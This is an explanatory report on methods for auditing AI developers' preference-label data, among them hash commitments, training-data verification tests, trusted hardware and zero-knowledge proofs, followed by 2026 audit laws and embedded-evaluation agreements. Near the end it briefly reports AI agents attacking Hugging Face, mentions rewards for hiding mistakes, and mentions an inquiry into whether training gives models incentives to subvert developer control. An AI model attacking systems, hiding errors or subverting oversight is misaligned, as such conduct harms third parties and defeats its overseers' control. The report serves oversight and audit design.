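A developer could mislead readers of its quality report by reviewing a batch it had already cleaned, or by drawing several samples and reporting the best one. Cleaning the 1,200 pairs that reviewers will see takes much less work than cleaning all 400,000. Outsiders therefore need some assurance that the developer chose the sample at random and trained its model on the dataset the sample came from.

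Developers could provide that assurance in several ways, listed here roughly in order of how hard they are to cheat.

| Arrangement | Who sees the records | Main thing left to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Only the developer | The developer's honesty |
| Published random sample | Everyone, for the sample | That the sampled dataset trained the model |
| Auditor on site | The auditor | The auditor's skill and independence |
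| Analysis on a sealed computer | Nobody, or a few reviewers | The hardware, and that the developer loaded the right data |
| Cryptographic proof | Nobody | That the labels are right |

A cryptographic proof can show that a model was trained on a particular dataset, but someone still has to read the records to find the wrong labels. A developer would probably have to combine two or more of these methods.

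### Statements and samples

In a signed statement, a company could explain how staff drew the sample and name the model they trained on the data. The company would risk action from customers or regulators if the statement were false. But the statement wouldn't reveal honest mistakes, such as a team unknowingly sampling from an old version of the dataset.

A published sample lets outsiders label the pairs again for themselves, but they can't tell whether 1,200 good records are random or hand-picked. A hash commitment solves this problem by fixing the contents of the dataset before anyone chooses the sample:

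1. The developer runs each record, including its label and the labelling instructions then in force, through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share one. The developer adds a secret random number to each record first, so that outsiders can't guess a record and test the guess.
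2. The developer joins the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single fingerprint remains. It publishes that fingerprint with the number of records and the name of the model.
3. The auditor then picks 1,200 record numbers at random, using a source that neither side controls, such as a later lottery draw.
4. The developer "opens" those records by handing over each one with its secret number and the 19 or so other fingerprints needed to recompute the published one.
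5. The auditor repeats the calculation. If the result matches, the record was in the dataset when the developer published the fingerprint.

After step 2, the developer can't swap a bad record for a better one, because the replacement would have a different fingerprint. It also can't clean only the sampled records, because it doesn't know which ones the auditor will pick. If 15% of the 400,000 labels are wrong, the developer would have to correct 40,000 of them in advance to bring the expected error rate down to 5%.

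The developer might withhold some records, perhaps for privacy reasons, so the auditor should report how many. If the developer withholds 60 of the 1,200 and reviewers find errors in 171 of the rest, the error rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 14% to 19%.

The bigger weakness is that a commitment doesn't show which data trained the model. For under $4,000, the developer could have another model label 400,000 easy pairs, add them to the committed dataset, and never train on them. If those labels were all correct, the measured error rate would fall from 15% to 7.5%, and every record would still open correctly.

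### An auditor on site

An auditor inside the company can check the training logs and code for evidence that the model was trained on the data, and can also test the model itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces tests for an auditor who has the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

In their scheme, the developer uses a hash of the whole dataset to generate the random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order of the training records. Changing one record changes the entire order. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, the developer is unlikely to have trained on something else and made up a matching dataset afterwards. When data arrives in batches, the developer generates a new order for each batch, which would suit preference data collected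 in rounds.

To test the fit, the auditor relies on the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the test compares two losses:

memorisation = average loss on held-out records − loss on this record

This figure should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the record. The 400,000 padding pairs would be detectable because their figures would change like those of records held out of training.

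The auditor can also estimate the maximum share of records the developer skipped. To do this, the auditor finds the jump size that 10% of held-out records fall below, then measures what share of the declared records also fall below it. If that share is 6%, the developer skipped at most about 60% of the declared records, and if it is 0.5%, at most about 5%. In the experiments, this method distinguished honest training from runs that had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

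When the auditor checks 1% of the records, these tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute. Choi and colleagues ran them on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on Pythia models with up to a billion, so the results don't establish how well the tests work on a commercial assistant. However, the memorisation effect was stronger in larger models.

The memorisation test can't find records that the developer used but did not declare, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Retraining the model from one checkpoint to the next and comparing the results can expose some of them, but it would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places, so a developer could hide one small batch of dirty data. The developer might also declare corrected labels after training on the originals. The declared data would then differ from the training data only in its preference labels. The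 main experiments used ordinary text, so they don't show whether the tests would detect the switch.

Alignment training is short enough that an auditor with suitable hardware could plausibly repeat an entire round of DPO or reward-model training and compare the result with the developer's. At 1,000 tokens each, 400,000 preference pairs come to 400 million tokens. A pre-training run on 10 trillion tokens is 25,000 times larger and far too expensive for an auditor to repeat. Small hardware variations prevent two runs on the same data from matching exactly, so the auditor would have to allow a margin of difference, and a few changed labels might go undetected within it.

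Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its answers during training, so the developer can't commit to them in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this among the limits of the method, along with the need to show the auditor confidential data, weights and code. The auditor could still check the data used to train the reward model, since that data exists beforehand, and then confirm that the developer used that reward model.

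### Sealed computers and cryptographic proofs

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides a computation from the rest of the machine. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed report of which program is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies both to safety tests. The auditor loads encrypted test code and questions, the developer loads an encrypted model, and the result goes into a public log with the attestation.

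A similar design could work for datasets. The developer would load the committed records, and the auditor's program would draw the sample, look for duplicates and copied test questions, and release only totals. Finding label errors would still require either an AI judge inside the environment, with all the problems of AI judges, or human reviewers who read the records on a locked terminal.

Everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware. The attestation also shows only that the program ran on whatever the developer loaded, so padding would work here too. But if the developer trained the model in the same kind of environment, the hardware could attest to the fingerprints of both the dataset and the finished model. That would link the two, which a hash commitment does not do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that support in graphics processors has made the technology practical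 for AI and lists cloud-based training among its uses.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to what a data audit needs. It describes how to prove that a model was trained from a public starting model, by a declared method, on a dataset the developer has committed to. The design is mainly for methods such as LoRA, which train a small set of added weights and leave the rest unchanged. A leading laboratory's starting model isn't public either, so the laboratory would have to commit to that as well.

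*ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to a dataset that an authority, such as a healthcare institution, has certified. For alignment data, the authority could be an independent auditor that measures a dataset's error rate before certifying it.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving a full training run as "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. Its method instead proves how well the finished model predicts text that the auditor specifies. Generating the proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations the paper covered. Checking the proof took less than half a second. The method is fast because it skips the training process, so it can't show which data trained the model.

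*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents trusted hardware as a less compute-intensive substitute for zero-knowledge proofs. Trusted hardware currently seems the better option for a large closed dataset, although an on-site auditor could start sooner than either.

### Objections and how to meet them

Developers most often object that they need to protect trade secrets. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish some training information because it is commercially sensitive, so it gives outside evaluators deep access. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI also worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having lab staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

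Developers should find an audit of label quality easier to accommodate than most audits, because it produces only a few percentages, which give a rival nothing to copy. The labelling instructions are more sensitive, but only the people who check disputed labels need to read them, and they can do so on site. The main risk is that the developer blocks an unflattering figure. Reuters found that some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the laboratory's consent. Before anyone sees the results, the developer and the auditor should therefore agree which figures the auditor will publish.

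Privacy is a more serious problem when the data includes users' conversations. Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote something, since a person may describe their own illness or employer. The developer can keep these records on site, or leave them unopened and let the auditor report the range of results they could produce. Annotators need protection too, because an audit could expose their mistakes to the vendor that employs them. Replacing their names with random codes lets the auditor see which labels came from the same person without learning who it was.

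Vendor contracts often forbid developers to release the data. A strictly worded contract might also prohibit letting an auditor read 1,200 records in the developer's office, even though that is not publication. This would delay audits of data the developer already has. For new data, a developer spending hundreds of thousands of dollars is in a good position to ask for a clause that permits audits.

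Some prompts, such as detailed questions about making pathogens, are dangerous to publish. The audit should still include them, because errors in the data that teaches a model to refuse could be among the most harmful. Specialists whom the developer trusts could review these prompts separately on site, and the auditor would publish only the error rate they found.

The developer also has an incentive to clean only what it expects auditors to examine. If it first commits to all ten of its datasets and the auditor then picks two at random each year, a neglected dataset has a 20% chance of being picked in a given year and a 59% chance of being picked at least once in four years. Cleaning a dataset because it might be audited is a good outcome, provided the developer trains on the cleaned version.

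A developer could improve its figure by dropping difficult questions, and this is harder to prevent. SaluteDevices may have done it unintentionally when it kept only unanimous labels. Error rates for each task would show some of this. Exchanging datasets would also help, because a model trained on easy questions should do worse on a neutral test.

### Whether current audits would reach the data

In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its stricter duties, including the audit, fall on "large frontier developers" (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Annual audits begin in 2028 at the earliest and cover whether the developer complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls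 for doing so (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Act deals with catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. Nothing in that list requires an auditor to count label errors. Audits may still cover labels indirectly, since developers must publish a safety framework and auditors check whether they follow it. If a developer promised in its framework to check the labels in its refusal data, an auditor could ask for evidence that it had done so.

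Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The public would see less. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit reports, although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterward.

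California has focused on regulating auditors. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that in 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry with standards for auditors' independence and integrity, and SB 813, which covers organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law already requires. If the signed version kept that definition, the registry doesn't oblige anyone to audit alignment data. It could still help a developer that volunteers for an audit, because readers would have more reason to trust an auditor who can be removed from the registry.

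President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the external auditor will assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work properly. These controls concern dangerous capabilities and hacking, so a company could meet every commitment without anyone examining its preference labels. The accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. However, the companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which could cover data quality.

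The most promising route is probably embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic employees who study alignment data can presumably read it, so METR may be able to as well. But METR's task is to assess risks, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see.

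OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the internal resources OpenAI offers assessors include "training and evaluation data", depending on what each evaluation needs. This is the clearest sign so far that outsiders could examine a leading laboratory's alignment data.

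The agreed work has other aims, however. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's pilot comes closer to checking data quality. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Apollo will be able to see relevant datasets and the rewards from reinforcement learning runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It might find serious grading errors, such as rewards for hiding a mistake, but a search for one kind of error would not produce an error rate for the dataset.

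Critics doubt that the access is deep enough even for the planned work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unflattering. Someone auditing labels could do without the internal messages, but the intellectual-property exception might let OpenAI withhold the labelling instructions.

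Auditors need time as well as access. METR's investigators spent only six days on site after the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Six days would not be enough to relabel a useful sample by hand. Apollo's team of six will have four months, or 24 person-months. Comparing a closed dataset with a public one would take about eight person-months, plus the specialists' time, so an audit of label quality would fit within an arrangement OpenAI has already accepted, if the company agreed to add it to the scope.
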